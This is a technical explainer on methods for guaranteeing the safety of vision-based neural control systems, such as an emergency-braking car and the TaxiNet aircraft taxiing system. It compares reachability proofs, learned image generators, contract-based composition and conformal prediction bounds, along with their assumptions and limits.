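Guarantees are harder to obtain for the perception network than for the rest of the system, and Cleaveland and colleagues settle for a probabilistic one in their 2025 braking study. Their theorem requires the model of the car and its controller to include every state the real ones could reach next. It also requires the perception model to give, for each band of distances, a range that contains the true detection probability at every distance in the band. All the ranges must be correct at once, so with 20 bands and a target of 95% confidence overall, each range needs 99.75% confidence.

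Test images give only the average detection rate in each distance band, so Cleaveland and colleagues widen each band's range of possible rates by the amount that a smooth fitted curve varies across that band. The proof assumes that the true rate varies no more than the curve does. They report that this largely held in their case studies, but a network with a narrow blind spot between 41 and 42 m would break the assumption. The model also treats detections as independent given the distance, so it leaves out long runs of misses with a shared cause, such as low sun.

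To prove something about every picture, instead of estimating a rate, one needs a mathematical description of the pictures.

### A learned image generator in place of the camera

Nobody can write down the set of all photographs of a stationary car 40 m ahead, so earlier work replaced the camera with a learned image generator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) builds on that work. Its generator takes the distance to the obstacle and four numbers called latent variables, and returns a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The latent variables represent everything else that can change the picture, such as the weather.

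The claim to be proved then concerns all the pictures that this generator can produce, which is a well-defined set. The generator, the perception network and the controller also form a single function that takes the car's distance, its speed and the latent values and returns a braking command. Existing tools can calculate bounds on such a function.

The braking benchmark covers starting distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. A grid divides these starts into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The car must stop before its distance reaches zero. The controller acts 20 times a second.

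For one cell, the tool computes a box that is certain to contain every state the car could be in one step later, whichever picture the generator produces. It then repeats the computation from each new box. If the car has stopped in every case before any box touches the obstacle, all the starts in the cell are safe, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated. But the boxes are always a little too large, and the excess grows with each step.

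The first method that Cai and colleagues tried could not prove a single cell safe, because it rounded each box of reachable states up to whole cells. For example, a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm in one step of 0.05 seconds. That can be just enough to cross into the next cell, and the method then treated all 60 cm of that cell as reachable. Over enough steps, these errors added up until the method calculated that even this slow car could reach the obstacle.

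Treating several steps as one calculation reduces the rounding. Cai and colleagues verified 384 cells with two steps at a time and 2,669 with three. Beyond three, the combined network became impractically large. Random simulations had found a crash in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 neither verified nor shown to crash.

Open cells reflect the limits of the calculation more than the safety of the car. When the controller acted only ten times a second, the car became slightly less safe, with crashes in 3,521 cells. But the number of open cells fell to 740, because the car moved farther in each step and rounding affected the calculation less.

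### Settling all 10,000 cells

In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* closed the gap. Its procedure settles every cell of the greyscale benchmark with the same generator. For each cell, it goes through the following steps until one of them gives an answer:

1. Simulate 5,000 random combinations of start and latent values, then search further near the most promising ones. A crash that survives a more precise recalculation marks the cell as falsified.
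2. Compute the boxes forward in time. This verified 2,208 cells.
3. Tighten the bounds, or cut the cell into smaller pieces and verify each piece. This verified another 551.
4. Treat several steps as one calculation. This verified only three.
5. Work backwards from the obstacle to show that the boxes computed so far cannot lead to a crash. This verified the remaining 3,774.

The table compares the results, including those for a colour version of the benchmark.

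| | 2024 method, greyscale | 2026 procedure, greyscale | 2026 procedure, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |

Falsification comes first because it takes the least compute and finds cells that contain a crash, where no proof can succeed. On this benchmark, the simulations removed more than a third of the cells before any proof began. The proofs needed a lot of compute. The greyscale benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 880 of them on the last fifth of the cells.

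The result also allows a check that is rarely possible, on a search that found no failure. In the earlier study, 5,000 random simulations per cell had found no crash in 6,537 cells. The later proofs show that 6,536 of these cells are safe and that the simulations had missed a crash in one. That is a very good record, but the conditions were favourable. The search made 50 million runs over only two starting quantities, and the images hardly varied.

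### Crashes that no camera could have prevented

Most of the falsified cells provide no information about perception. The benchmark counts a state as unsafe when the distance is zero or less. The car's strongest braking is 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. Averaged over the full range of speeds and distances, this exceeds the starting distance in about 31.5% of starts, and the car would fail in those even with perfect perception. This is a rough calculation for comparison and does not come from either paper.

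By comparison, 34.6% of the cells are falsified. Part of the difference is due to rounding, since a single crash makes the whole cell count as falsified and the simulated car can change its speed only every 0.05 seconds. After accounting for both, roughly 3,300 cells contain at least one start from which even full braking is too late to prevent a crash. In the remaining falsified cells, about 150, better decisions would have prevented every crash.

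Those 150 cells lie along the edge of what is physically possible, where braking slightly late is enough to cause a crash. Either the network or the controller could be at fault. To find out which, a tester would have to repeat the failing runs with true distances in place of the network's estimates, as Fremont and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

### What the braking proof covers

The main weakness of the greyscale result is that its proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each of the generator's four latent variables. These variables are designed to follow a standard normal distribution, so values between −1 and 1 are common, and a random draw would put all four in the proof's range about four times in a billion. The proof therefore probably covers little more than one picture for each distance, and there is no way to tell which lighting or weather that picture represents.

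The colour version in *Stochastic World Models* improves on this by replacing the old kind of generator with a small one of about 29,000 parameters. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead, so a verified cell is safe for any sun height, even one that changes between images. The generated images also resemble the originals more closely, scoring 0.82 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The earlier colour generator scored 0.49, and with over 130 times as many parameters, it was too large to verify on the available hardware.

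After 550 GPU-hours, 1,825 colour cells remained open, nearly all of them because the procedure had not reached them. Finishing them would bring the total to an estimated 3,600 GPU-hours. The proof would still not cover fog, rain or unusual paint, because the generator cannot produce them on demand.

The colour result also depends on a change to the perception network. The original benchmark uses attention layers, which are common in modern vision systems and let a network relate distant parts of an image. Tools for bounding networks handle attention layers poorly, so the main result uses a convolutional network instead. In a smaller test, three networks each got about 10 GPU-hours, starting from the same block of cells.

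| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

At similar size and accuracy, attention halves the number of cells. The large attention network is more than twice as accurate as the other two, but it allows only a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional one. An engineer may have to choose between the most accurate network and the one that is easiest to verify. Even the large attention network is far smaller than AlexNet, and the images have only 1,024 pixels.

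All of these guarantees apply to the system with the generator in it, so they don't cover real photographs that the generator cannot reproduce. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. The later study trained and tested its colour generator on images from the driving simulator CARLA, and no theorem limits how far the generated images may differ from a camera's. The study also doesn't rule out rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

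### Combining tests, proofs and a manufacturer's word

ScenicProver does not provide certainty, but it requires less than methods that do. The user divides a system into components and writes a contract for each one, specifying what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a computer-checked proof, random simulations, or an assumption the user enters. The tool then works out what the contracts imply for the whole system and lists everything the conclusion depends on.

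Its braking example has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and the car uses the median of their three distances. The manufacturers are assumed to guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is accurate to within 0.1 m if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median is also accurate to within 0.1 m, whatever the camera reports. For example, if the true distance is 20 m and the radar, laser and camera give 20.1, 19.9 and 35 m, the car uses 20.1 m.

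These conditions hold in 35% of the scenes, so those scenes need no simulation and all the testing can go into the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, Vin and colleagues could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Without the sensor guarantees, the same testing time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the divided analysis passed within 15 minutes.

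The 94.59% is what remains after subtracting the two possible kinds of failure from 100%. The tests put accurate perception at 95.59% or better, and the user assumes that full braking works as specified at least 99% of the time. In the worst case the two kinds of failure never coincide, so together they account for 4.41% + 1% = 5.41% of runs. That is about one failure in 18 runs, which is far too many for a real car, but the example is meant to show the method.

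Vin and colleagues say the weaker figure comes from testing the system as a monolith, but in the braking case that baseline also splits the car into parts. It tests whether the perceived distance stays within 0.1 m of the truth in all conditions, then adds the same assumption about the brakes. Many errors above 0.1 m would presumably be harmless, so a test that counted how often the car came too close might have given a higher bound than either figure.

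The second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, has a fully undivided baseline. In eight hours, 1,752 simulations of the whole drone found no failure, so the success rate is at least 99.61% with 99.9% confidence. The divided analysis ran 1,738 simulations, also without a failure, but its sample included another 1,980 scenes that the proofs already covered. Each of those scenes counts as a successful run but takes no simulation time, which roughly doubles the number of runs and raises the lower bound to 99.81%.

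The guarantee for the braking car depends on several assumptions. The sensor guarantees must be true, the speedometer must be exact, the brakes must be as reliable as stated, and the pieces of evidence must be independent of one another. The mix of scenes must also match the one the car will meet. Although the subject is systems that learn, this example runs no neural network. The simulated camera adds a little random noise to the true distance. The guarantee covers that simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

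### Dividing the drive instead of the car

Simulations of short drives can also be combined to estimate what happens on a long one. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, from October 2026, simulates a driving program separately on straight roads, bends, junctions and roundabouts. For a straight road followed by a junction, it reuses the junction runs and gives more weight to those that start in states in which cars often leave the straight road.

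This method requires that the program's next action depend only on the current state, and that the states at the end of one piece overlap with those at the start of the next. A car whose tracker keeps information from earlier images violates the first condition unless the tester includes that information in the state. Poor overlap caused the largest error in the experiments. The method estimated a probability of 0.43 for a requirement about sustained steering on a straight road followed by three other pieces in random order, while direct simulation gave 0.31.

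The method produces estimates with no limit on how wrong they might be, so an estimate of zero failures cannot replace the 300 clean runs. The results apply to one driving program in the MetaDrive simulator.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divide a journey by lighting instead. They return to TaxiNet, the Boeing system for taxiing aircraft, and build one perception error model from bright pictures and another from dark ones. The network estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures and 54% of dark ones. They then calculate exactly the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, assuming it very probably starts on the line and pointing along it.

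| Light during the two halves of the run | Highest probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One model built from all the pictures | 0.307 |

The last row shows the error caused by averaging over lighting conditions. A single model fitted to all the images in effect resamples the lighting at every step, so it underestimates the risk on a dark runway and greatly overestimates it on a bright one. Separate models for each lighting condition keep the lighting fixed for as long as it would really last.

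Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys whose segments may come in any order. If every kind of segment has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the aircraft in a condition where the same limit applies to the next segment, then a journey of k segments has an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, a journey of ten segments has an error probability of at most 9.6%.

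These numbers are exact for the model, but its error rates come straight from the pictures, without the margins for sampling error that Cleaveland and colleagues add. The guarantee therefore applies to the real aircraft only if the pictures represent each lighting condition well and nothing else causes long runs of errors within a condition.

### Bounding the network's error over a whole run

Conformal prediction avoids modelling the errors at all. Record a number of drives, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. With N drives and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the error in position

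⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". If the next drive is like the recorded ones, its largest error will stay within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose a team has recorded 99 approaches by a braking car that estimates its distance from the obstacle. For α = 5%, the bound is found by taking the largest error from each approach and choosing the 95th smallest of those 99 values. If that is 4 m, the network's error will stay within 4 m throughout a new approach with a probability of at least 95%. The car in the earlier example could tolerate an overestimate of up to 6.7 m from 20 m/s, so a new approach from that speed would end in a crash at most 5% of the time.

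Each drive contributes a single number, so it doesn't matter whether errors within a drive are related. If low sun spoils 20 images in a row, they count as one bad drive. This avoids the problem of related errors, which makes perception error models unreliable for rare crashes.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) refine the bound in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. A network may make larger errors in some states, for example at high speed, where images blur. A single bound for the whole drive would then be larger than necessary in almost every other state. They use an optimiser to divide the states into regions and split α among them, and calculate a separate bound for each region.

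Geng and colleagues then feed these bounds into the same kind of box calculation as in the braking proofs, with a range of possible errors in place of an image generator. If no box touches the unsafe states, the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α. They tried this on a standard control problem with a camera, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the boxes were much smaller than with bounds that vary only with time.

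The method needs the vehicle's equations of motion and recorded drives that are independent of one another and use the same controller as future drives. Retraining the network requires new recordings, and so does changing the controller, because a new controller takes the car through different states. In return, the data can come from a real camera, and the guarantee then applies to the real car as long as the equations are right and the roads and weather stay like those in the recordings.

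The method still needs many drives to guarantee a low failure probability. For the formula to return one of the recorded errors, the number of drives N must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the guaranteed failure probability. With 19 drives, the lowest failure probability a team can guarantee is 5%, and guaranteeing one in a million would take 999,999 drives.
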